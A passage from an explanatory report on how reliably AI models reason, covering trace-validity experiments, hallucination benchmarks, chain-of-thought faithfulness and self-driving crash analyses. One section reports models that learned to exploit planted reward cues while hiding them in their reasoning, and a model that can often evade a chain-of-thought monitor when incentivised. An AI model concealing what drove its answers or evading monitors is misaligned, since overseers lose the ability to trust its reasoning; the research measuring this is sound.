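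Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, closed this gap by training networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The working shown in the training data was the log of A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* picks the candidate cell with the smallest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal, marks it as closed, and lists its open neighbours as candidates. A checking program can replay such a log, called a trace. It rejects the trace if, for example, a step enters a wall or closes a cell that was never a candidate, or if the trace leads to a different path from the one in the answer.

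Each model trained on 500,000 mazes. Some models saw the correct trace for each maze and others saw a trace from a different maze, but the final path in the training data was always correct. The table gives results on 1,000 new mazes of the kind used in training.

| Training data | Mazes solved | Valid traces among solved mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor mazes, no traces | 10.0% | – |
| Corridor mazes, correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
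| Corridor mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% |
| Cave-like mazes, correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Cave-like mazes, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% |

The rows for correct traces are direct evidence against the strong form. Every trace in the training data was valid and the test mazes came from the same source, yet the generated traces were invalid for 2.3% of the solved corridor mazes and 18.9% of the solved cave-like mazes. The test is strict, since one bad step anywhere in a long trace counts as a failure, but a model guaranteed to make only valid inferences would pass it.

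More surprisingly, models trained on swapped traces, which had nothing to do with the maze in question, did at least as well as those trained on correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent format matters more to accuracy than correct meaning. Whatever the explanation, a high score on final answers was not evidence that the model had learned the search procedure.

Correct answers were also less likely to have valid traces on harder problems. In a separate run with 50,000 mazes, 87.9% of the correct answers had valid traces at the lengths used in training, compared with 51.8% for the longest test mazes. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found the same pattern in grade-school mathematics. In a network trained on valid traces, 31.6% of the correct answers to the hardest problems had invalid traces. More than half of those invalid traces passed every check of form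 and arithmetic, and failed only when a program compared their steps with the problem statement. The paper adds that an invalid trace does not prove that the network did no useful reasoning internally.

### New combinations of familiar steps

In real use, models constantly face combinations that are not in any data set, so it matters whether a model that has mastered single steps can combine them in new ways. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on two operations. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, with the intermediate string written out.

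Two operations give four possible pairings. A model scored 100% on pairings from its training data. When the training data left out the pairing that moves the first letter to the end twice, the model wrote the correct intermediate string every time but the correct final string in only 0.01% of cases.

The opposite fault appeared when they trained a model on the two different operations in one order and tested it on the reverse order. All its answers were right, but all its intermediate strings were wrong. This is possible because both orders give the same result. For example, APPLE becomes CCYRN through either NCCYR or PPLEA.

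The model quickly learned the missing pairing from further training in which about 0.015% of the examples showed it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them. Their experiment supports this for models trained on very narrow data. Training on only three kinds of problem does little to make a model learn the general instruction "apply whichever operations the question names", and most language models are trained on far more varied data.

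*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through theory. It cites an experiment in which developers added sentences with more deeply nested phrases to a model's training data, and the model then parsed nesting down to the added depth and no further. In its analysis, a network that answers in one pass through a fixed number of layers can match the rule over any finite range but must depart from it outside that range. This argument depends on the single pass, so it doesn't cover a model that writes intermediate steps, which gets another pass for each piece of text.

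*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) reports much better generalisation under those conditions. Models trained on short or restricted chains of operations on sequences could handle longer combinations absent from the training data, while models trained without intermediate steps could not. Stating the current result explicitly in the working was crucial, because each step then contained everything needed for the next.

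Their theorem explains why this can work. If a chain goes wrong, its first wrong step started from a correct state. So the chance that the chain fails is at most the sum of each step's chance of error on correct states. If each of 100 steps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chain fails at most 1% of the time. Liang and colleagues prove a version of this bound for the loss used in training, and show that in general it must grow with the number of steps.

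Dziri and colleagues had argued from similar mathematics that long chains inevitably fail. With an error rate of 1% per step and no recovery, a chain of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the error rate is ε and the model has a chance c of recovering at each step after an error, their bound on success in very long chains becomes c/(c + ε). When ε is 1%, the bound is 9% if c is 0.1%, but 90% if c is 9%. They assumed that recovery would be rare, which may not be true of a model that checks and corrects its own work.

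The two theorems are compatible. The dispute is over how accurate individual steps remain in unfamiliar problems. The theorem by Liang and colleagues assumes that those steps resemble the ones in training, and if they do not, its bound gains an extra term for the mismatch.

### Getting a network to learn multiplication

*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) gives an example of what happens when the working omits the current state. Asked for 983 × 43, a very small model correctly produced the partial products 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9, but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format required it to add all the terms in one step. Running totals, starting with 36,000 + 2,700 = 38,700, would have split this into five easier additions.

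In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to the network's internal values. They added a loss term that trained the model to predict the running sum from these values, and it then learned multi-digit multiplication without needing cleaner examples.

The spacing between digits in training data can affect how well a model learns to multiply. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports on small models that multiplied two four-digit numbers without written working. One with 4.8 million parameters got 89% of the products exactly right when the digits had spaces between them, and 1% when they did not. An auditor checking whether the products in the training data were correct would have found no difference between the two formats.

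*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports the most impressive generalisation. The researchers trained Mamba, a type of network that carries a running memory through the text, on written working for multiplication problems whose first number had up to 20 digits. The working included calls to an external tool. The network then multiplied reliably at every length tested, up to 1,000 digits. No finite test can prove that a network has learned the rule, and the tool contributed to this result. But it is hard to see how a shortcut tied to the training lengths could still work on numbers fifty times longer.

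These results support the narrower claim, which the theorems did not rule out. Training did produce the rule, or something very close to it, when the design and procedure suited the task. Success depended on the loss, the layout of the digits, the form of the intermediate steps and the type of network.

### Gains from curated data

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest case for choosing data carefully. The Microsoft researchers trained phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of "textbook quality" web data and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. The model solved 50.6% of the tasks in HumanEval, a test of short programs, on its first attempt. *Dr. Boot* (2025) compares this with CodeGen-Mono, which scored 29.3% with 12 times as many parameters and 82 times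 as much training text.

That is a large gain, although phi-1 still failed almost half the tasks and the comparison does not isolate data quality. The models came from different teams, phi-1 received extra training on programming exercises, and some of its training material came from a more capable model. The score also measures only whether programs pass tests, not how the model arrived at them.

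For its successor, phi-1.5, Microsoft added roughly 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on common sense and general knowledge, seeded with 20,000 selected topics. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) concludes that a good data set takes repeated revision and "a deep understanding of knowledge gaps". Quality therefore depends partly on what a particular model lacks, which makes it harder to certify a data set on its own. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) reports that traces that all end in the right answer can differ in their value for training, and that some continue long after reaching the answer.

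### Rewards for answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts at a problem, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics, code and mazes, a program can score each attempt by checking the final answer. Developers of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 have used this method on a large scale, so it matters whether the models' gains come from better data or from better checking.

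Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, analysed a puzzle made of two separate chains of arrows in jumbled order. Given the arrows 3→7, 5→2, 7→1 and 2→8, for example, the model must name the end of the chain that starts at 3, which is 1. It earns a reward only if it names the right end. They proved that a simplified one-layer network trained this way learns to follow the arrows one at a time and can then solve longer chains than it saw in training.

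A model that wanders back and forth along the chain before reaching the end earns the same reward as one that goes straight there, so the preference for the direct route comes from the training process. The proof also requires that enough of the training puzzles start near the end of a chain. As the share of these easy puzzles approaches zero, learning becomes infeasible, even though every puzzle and every reward is still correct. The researchers report that experiments with larger language models on mathematics agree with the theory.

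Valmeekam and colleagues show that when a program checks only the answer, further training can improve a model's answers while making its steps valid less often. They trained their maze models further with rewards for correct paths. The model trained on cave-like mazes with correct traces went from solving 56.2% of mazes to 89.1%, while the share of its solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On corridor mazes, validity rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. The model trained on swapped traces solved 99.5% of corridor mazes but produced no valid traces.

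Training with rewards can also help models handle unfamiliar inputs. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a model trained on combined tasks beat the original model on every shifted version of two problems, though its advantage was smaller on graphs with few connections.

On balance, this evidence favours checking. The model in the maze experiment improved through its own attempts, which a program marked, without new worked solutions from the researchers. Data still matter, because the theorem does not hold without a suitable mix of easy and hard problems. But a checker improves the part of the work it checks, so if safety depends on valid steps, a program has to check the steps, as proof assistants do in mathematics.

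### From small models to frontier systems

BERT and GPT-3 are old models, so their scores in these experiments can't be used to estimate how often a current model errs. Frontier systems have far more parameters, are trained on much more varied data, and undergo long reinforcement learning. Several of the failures above also disappeared when researchers changed the format or the training objective.

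The logic puzzle results still show that good data alone do not guarantee valid inference, since they failed to secure it even in a small network whose design could represent the rule. A supporter could argue that good data suffice above a certain model size, but then the guarantee depends on the model as well as the data.

Some evidence comes from larger models. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they gave further training to models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Valmeekam and colleagues largely reproduced their results with an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers did not control the earlier training data in either case. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys work on released models and traces their human-like biases to the training text, the network design, and later training on human ratings. One such bias, sensitivity to the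 order of information, can arise from the design whatever the data contain.

Outsiders cannot repeat the controlled experiments on a frontier system, because its developer does not publish the training data. They can still test for shortcuts by changing the names, numbers or length of a problem while keeping its rule the same.

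## Measured reasoning errors in current models

Tests of released models check for three faults. A model may give a false answer instead of saying that it does not know, reach a correct answer through an invalid step, or give reasoning that does not reflect how it got the answer. Each fault needs its own scoring method, and a low rate of one does not imply a low rate of another.

### False answers where the model could have abstained

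AA-Omniscience tests factual recall and explicitly allows models to abstain (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It was developed by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident, and they have no access to search or other tools.

A second model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in the four categories, then

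hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model did not answer correctly. A rate of 51% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 51% of those questions and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. It does not mean that half of all the model's answers are false. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions that the model got wrong, shown in the last column below.

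| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 92% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 8% |

The GPT-5 figures are from Jackson and colleagues. The GPT-5.5 figures and the hallucination rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. The other figures in the two middle columns were taken directly, or calculated with simple arithmetic, from two Artificial Analysis reports of September 2026, one on GPT-6 Astra and the other titled *Gemini 4 Argon*.

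From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's models got 20 points better at recalling facts but somewhat worse at abstaining when they lacked the answer. GPT-6 Astra then improved on both. Recall and abstention can therefore change separately, and an audit of the facts in the training data would be relevant mainly to recall.

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have almost the same Omniscience Index, 43 and 42, although Astra gives about two and a half times as many wrong answers. The scores are close because the index deducts only one point for an error. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring scheme, that penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, which is far too low for a dosing system. Their 90% threshold deducts nine points for each error. On the same replies, Argon would then score about −18 and Astra about −107, both below the zero they would get for answering nothing. The models might abstain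 more often if the instructions mentioned the heavier penalty, but nobody can assume that they would.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on the new version are not comparable with those in the table. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on the new version, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. These figures imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, so about one in fourteen of its definite answers was false. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly (68%), but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. As of the end of October, Google had released Carbon only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

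Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 4%. On the earlier version, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Any model can lower its rate by declining most questions, so the rate needs to be read together with accuracy.

Jackson and colleagues selected questions that were hard for frontier models, so these error rates are probably higher than those in everyday use. The test also covers recall rather than inference. It is relevant to the training-data claim because it shows how often models still state falsehoods when explicitly invited not to.

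### Errors with sources at hand

Many vendors say their products look facts up to avoid hallucinating. HalluHard, a test by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, measures how often models hallucinate with and without web search. It consists of 950 conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model adds two follow-up questions to each. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

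The researchers checked whether each cited source existed and, separately, whether it supported the claim. On research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of claims that the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. A reader who only confirms that the source exists would miss most of the remaining errors.

These results support IntraFind's cautious statement that retrieval makes wrong answers much less likely, but count against its data sheet's promise that the danger is gone. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.5 several times, so the exact rates are out of date.

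### Whether reasoning models hallucinate more

Developers train reasoning models, mostly on mathematics, logic and code, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In 2025, the evidence on how this training affects factual accuracy was mixed. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-R1 answered more factual questions correctly than its predecessor, while OpenAI found that its more powerful model o3 hallucinated more than o1. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the order and kind of training.

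The study compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, or with the most closely related models available. The models answered factual questions from SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA, and another language model judged the answers.

Four models were trained first on worked examples and then with rewards for answers that a program could check. All four became more accurate on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Models trained only with rewards mostly got worse, and one fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Five other models were trained only on worked examples, usually written by a stronger model. Their average accuracy across the two sets fell by between 0.4 and 9.6 points.

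Developers choose such worked examples for their quality, yet the five models became less accurate about facts when trained on them without a later stage of rewards. This is a problem for anyone who would certify only the training data. Yao and colleagues suggest that the models copied the form of long reasoning without learning to use it to search their own knowledge. They also found that both of the shorter training routes weakened the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

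However, the study was not a controlled experiment, because it compared finished models that differed in size and training data as well as training procedure. The scoring also counts "I don't know" as a failure, like a false answer, and some of the models trained only with rewards got stuck in repetition, so part of the measured fall may have nothing to do with false statements. The study shows that developers cannot assume that better mathematical reasoning brings better factual accuracy, but it does not establish how large the effect is in today's models.

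### Right answers with invalid steps

Finding invalid steps requires checking a model's working as well as its answer. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) did this for released models in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. They rewrote mathematical inequalities as short-answer questions, such as finding the largest constant for which an inequality holds.

A simple problem of this kind is to find the largest C such that a² + b² ≥ C·ab for all positive a and b. Suppose a model tries a = b = 1, which shows that C cannot be more than 2, and answers 2. The answer is right, but the inference is invalid, because one pair of numbers cannot show that C = 2 works for all the others. The missing step is that a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)², which is never negative.

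One automatic judge checked each solution's final answer, and four checked its steps for conclusions drawn from special cases, gaps in the logic, unjustified approximations and miscalculations. A solution passed only if all five judges accepted it. Even leading models such as OpenAI's o1 passed on fewer than 10% of the problems, and one model scored 65.5 percentage points lower by this standard than on final answers alone.

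That gap is so wide partly because models can guess answers to inequality problems from special cases, and partly because the judges held solutions to the standard of a complete proof. The judges were language models, which can make marking mistakes. The models tested are also old, so the 10% may not reflect current models. But the experiment shows that scoring only final answers can miss many reasoning errors.

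Some commercial tests are now graded in a similar way. In the current version of its legal work test, Artificial Analysis compares each document a model writes with the source files. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every listed criterion.

### Stated reasoning and its actual causes

Because researchers cannot simply look up what made a network give an answer, they test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that should influence the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they counted its chain of thought as faithful only if it acknowledged the hint.

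Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. A further experiment trained models in six environments where following a planted cue to a wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to use the cue on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

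Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models without planting misleading cues in the prompts. They asked pairs of reversed questions, for example whether one place is south of another and then whether the second is south of the first. Some models repeatedly answered "yes" to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. At least one argument in each such pair must have justified an answer the model had reached some other way. The rate of these contradictions was 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode.

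Claude 3.7 Sonnet does badly on Anthropic's measure and almost perfectly on the reversed questions, but the two percentages have different denominators. Anthropic counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, while the reversed questions measure how often contradictions occur in ordinary use. A safety engineer would need both figures, because a model that rarely contradicts itself may still not disclose an improper influence on its answer.

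A model can also follow a hint without writing out any steps. On harder tasks, it may need the written steps to reach an answer, in which case they are harder to fake. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) supports this. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon appears to agree. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a summary by the newsletter writer thezvi, the model's chain of thought is readable by default. The model can often evade a monitor of that text when it has an incentive to, but it then performs worse on hard tasks.

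A chain of thought is better evidence of how a model did a long calculation than of how it made a quick judgement, such as classing a patient as low risk.

### Older failures and newer models

The survey by Song and colleagues lists many more kinds of error than these tests measure. Models lose track of updated information because earlier information interferes, and they stick to a familiar pattern after the rules have changed. Irrelevant details can cause errors in deduction, an early number can bias later estimates towards it, and two logically equivalent wordings of a question can get different answers. Song and colleagues distinguish plain failures from robustness problems, in which a model does well on a standard test but fails after a minor change to it.

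Much of the evidence behind this list concerns models that are no longer current. GPT-3 largely failed questions about what other people believe, and GPT-4 still struggled with tasks of this kind that are trivial for children. The later o1-mini could solve many of the standard tests, though small changes to a problem could still cause it to make mistakes. A developer can use the survey as a list of faults to test for, but needs new measurements to find out which ones a particular model still has.

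The common claim that generative AI cannot do mathematics reliably needs the same care. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and its Tier 4 problems are research-level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems, missing about one. The model later solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

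The sceptical view is therefore out of date as a claim about ability. The score is also good evidence that most of the model's mathematical reasoning was sound, because mistaken steps are unlikely to cancel out in nearly every problem. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because the test checks only final answers and 43 problems are far too few to show that errors are rare enough for a safety function. Writing a correct answer key was also difficult. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

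Success in research mathematics does not automatically carry over to other work. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in only 31% of its attempts on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents. Requiring an attempt to meet every criterion is much stricter than averaging over the criteria, but a missed condition in a maintenance manual can matter as much as a wrong calculation.

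### Average scores and long chains of steps

Average accuracy does not show which cases a model gets wrong. Suppose a dosing model gives the wrong dose to every infant under 5 kg and the right dose to every other patient. If those infants account for one prescription in a thousand, the model is 99.9% accurate. A second model with the same accuracy might make rare errors of a few milligrams spread over all patients, and a hospital could not distinguish the two by their average scores.

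Averages from real tests also hide differences of this kind. In the original AA-Omniscience results, the leading models in the six subject areas came from three laboratories, so the best model overall was not the best in every field.

Test questions may also have leaked into the training data. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a perfect score on one test of exploiting software flaws but acknowledges a concern that exposure to historical flaws affected the results (OpenAI). Leakage does not seem to distort AA-Omniscience scores much. Across 86 models, the average difference between scores on its published and unpublished questions was 0.2 points.

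Long tasks raise another difficulty, because small error rates per step add up, as in the argument of Dziri and colleagues about long chains. If every step is equally reliable, the chance that a chain of 50 steps contains no error is:

- at 99% per step, 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%
- at 99.9% per step, 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

These percentages are illustrative, not measurements of any model. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another. It also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake.

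If errors are not independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right could complete anywhere between 50% and 99% of 50-step chains without error. Such chains contain half an error on average. If no chain contains more than one error, half of all chains have one. At the other extreme, all the errors could fall in 1% of chains that are wrong at every step, leaving the other 99% perfect. Real errors probably cluster somewhat, since a model that misunderstands a problem is likely to go wrong repeatedly. Clustering raises the share of perfect chains above the 61% expected under independence, but the flawed chains then contain more errors on average.

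Self-correction can help a great deal. If a model independently finds and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, 99% reliability per step becomes 99.9%, and the share of error-free chains rises from 61% to 95%. One chain in twenty would still contain an error. Reducing that to one in a thousand would require each step to be about 99.998% reliable after correction.

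## Reasoning failures recorded in deployed systems

Benchmarks can miss faults that their designers didn't think to test for. Records from deployed systems help fill that gap, and some of the best come from self-driving cars. Since June 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems.

### Four kinds of crash

In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), Mary Cummings sorts California crashes into four groups. She is an engineering professor and former Navy pilot who has advised NHTSA on safety.

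| Group | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detections | 50% | The car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there, and the vehicle behind runs into it |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | The car fails to allow for what another road user does |
| Missed detections | 10% | The car runs into something it did not detect, such as a pole or gate |
| Planning mistakes | 7% | The car senses the scene correctly but chooses a bad path, for example around a cyclist |

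Cummings dates these figures to 2023, but they probably cover two years. Her slides, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, label the crash data 2022–2023. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), a trade-press article on her research, lists more than 200 crashes by Cruise, Waymo and Zoox over two years. By that count, the largest group contains about a hundred crashes.

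The false detections are only "possible" ones because Cummings infers them from rear-end collisions, which do not show what the self-driving car had detected. In the 2025 paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings writes that the exact number is unknown and that false detections caused twice as many crashes as missed ones. With missed detections at 10%, false detections would be at 20%, not 50%.

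She contrasts the 50% with around 30% for human drivers. But a high share of rear-end collisions can also be a sign of good driving. Suppose a human driver has ten crashes, and in three of them another vehicle hits the car from behind. A self-driving car that has the same three rear-end collisions but avoids four of the other seven crashes has six crashes. Half of those are rear-end collisions, even though the car made no false detections.

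Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, found that other vehicles ran into the back of California's self-driving test cars 17.2 times per million miles between 2014 and early 2020. Human drivers in a study that recorded ordinary driving were struck from behind 3.6 times per million miles. Part of the gap comes from where the companies test, since the human rate rises to 6.6 on urban streets and 7.6 in business districts. Waymo's rate of 10.4 did not differ significantly from the business-district rate, but Cruise's rate in central San Francisco was 43.6.

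Goodall then separated moving cars from stopped ones. The test cars had such crashes at about the same rate as human drivers on comparable streets while moving, but while stopped they had 8.9 per million miles, compared with 1.8 for human drivers in business districts. He concluded that where and when the cars stop is a more plausible cause than sudden braking. For example, a driver who expects the car ahead to roll through a right turn on red may run into it if it makes a full stop.

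This makes false detections less likely to be the main cause but does not rule them out. Cruise's cars were moving in 47 of their 67 rear-end crashes, and a car that had braked to a stop for a shadow could be recorded as stopped. The cars have also changed since 2020. In newer federal data, rear-end collisions made up 31% of 1,437 light-vehicle crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 (Espeland, 2026, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*).

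Some cars do brake for obstacles that are not there. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings reports that NHTSA had received 758 complaints about this from Tesla drivers by May 2022. Those cars had driver assistance rather than full self-driving, so the complaints do not help to estimate what share of robotaxi crashes such braking accounts for. The 50% figure is best read as a rough upper limit on that share.

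### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cummings's main example of others acting unexpectedly is a collision in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He reached his own conclusions but depended on the evidence in Cruise's reports.

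| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against the signal; the Cruise car is doing about 5.5 mph |
| −7.7 | The car predicts that she will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane; the car is doing about 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the system does not consider one |
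| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, at the last moment when braking could prevent contact |
| −0.41 | The car's collision checker predicts an imminent collision |
| −0.25 | The car sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly registers a side impact |
| +1.78 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
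| +8.8 | It comes to rest |

The timeline contradicts Cummings's claim that the car sped up despite predicting this collision at least seven seconds in advance. At that point, it predicted that the pedestrian would cross its lane, which the pedestrian did safely. The collision warning came 0.41 seconds before impact. Cummings is right that the car accelerated while the pedestrian was in its lane, and Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's rule that drivers slow down for people in crosswalks.

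The car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, contrary to Cummings's further claim that it "forgot" her because computer vision has no memory. Tracking failed after the Nissan hit her, so the car had the wrong position for her when it struck her and registered the collision as something hitting its side.

Because of that mistake, the car followed its program's rule for side impacts, which was to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop on the spot. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it moved off to find a better place to stop. Pulling over had a terrible result, but it followed validly from the program's rules and two false premises.

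The earlier fault, at −4.8 seconds, is a better example of poor reasoning. The system had predicted paths for both the Nissan and the pedestrian. It compared each of these paths with its own planned path but never compared them with each other, so it did not conclude that the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide.

Better data would have helped with only some of these problems. A correct map would have removed one contributing cause, and more examples of people lying close to a car might have improved the tracking. But Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Auditing the training data would not have changed how the system compared paths or what it did after a side impact. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for a remote operator before moving again. A runtime monitor could have enforced that restriction.

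Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, since people need at least 1.1 seconds to react even to an expected hazard. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on. Koopman objects to the first comparison because the industry advertises that its cars react faster than humans, and the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian by braking the moment she entered its lane.

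### Correct sensing and wrong conclusions

Cummings classifies a March 2023 crash, in which a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, as a missed detection. But she reports in IEEE Spectrum that the car's lidar, a laser range-finder, had detected the bus correctly. The system rejected the correct lidar data in favor of a wrong estimate of the rear's position, based on the dimensions of an ordinary bus. More articulated buses in the training data might well have prevented this, which is consistent with the weak form of the data claim.

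In June 2022 another Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because it predicted that an oncoming car would also turn. The oncoming car was going too fast to turn, so it went straight and hit the Cruise car, injuring people in both. If the system had measured that speed, its prediction conflicted with its own data. Of the crashes described here, this one comes closest to an invalid inference.

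Waymo's school-bus recall is harder to classify. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its self-driving software because its cars repeatedly drove around stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States. Cummings counts this as a planning mistake and notes that nobody had been injured. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, while pupils were boarding, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. The board still listed the case as open in April.

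An incident a month after the recall suggests that the repair was incomplete, though the incident may have had a different cause. A programmer can easily write the rule "stop for a school bus that is loading children", but the car also has to recognise the bus and its signals. The car may have missed the signals, which would be a perception error, or recognised them and driven on, which would be a planning error. Each error would need a different repair.

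### Invented text in medicine and law

Most reported hallucinations in medicine and law are false statements of fact. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that affects speech. About 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. *Careless Whisper* judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they added violence or false associations. Inventions were more common when speakers paused for longer.

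In these cases, the system produced likely text where the recording held little or no speech. It was not reasoning from premises, so the error is closer to a car braking for a shadow than to a mistake in logic. The 1% rate is per short audio segment, so the chance that a long consultation contains some invented text could be much higher.

When software writes clinical notes, a low error rate per sentence can still leave errors in many notes. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences that a language model had written from consultation transcripts. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and classed 44% of the hallucinations as major. If errors were independent, about a quarter of notes with 20 sentences would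 contain at least one. The rate in a clinic, where doctors can correct the draft, may differ.

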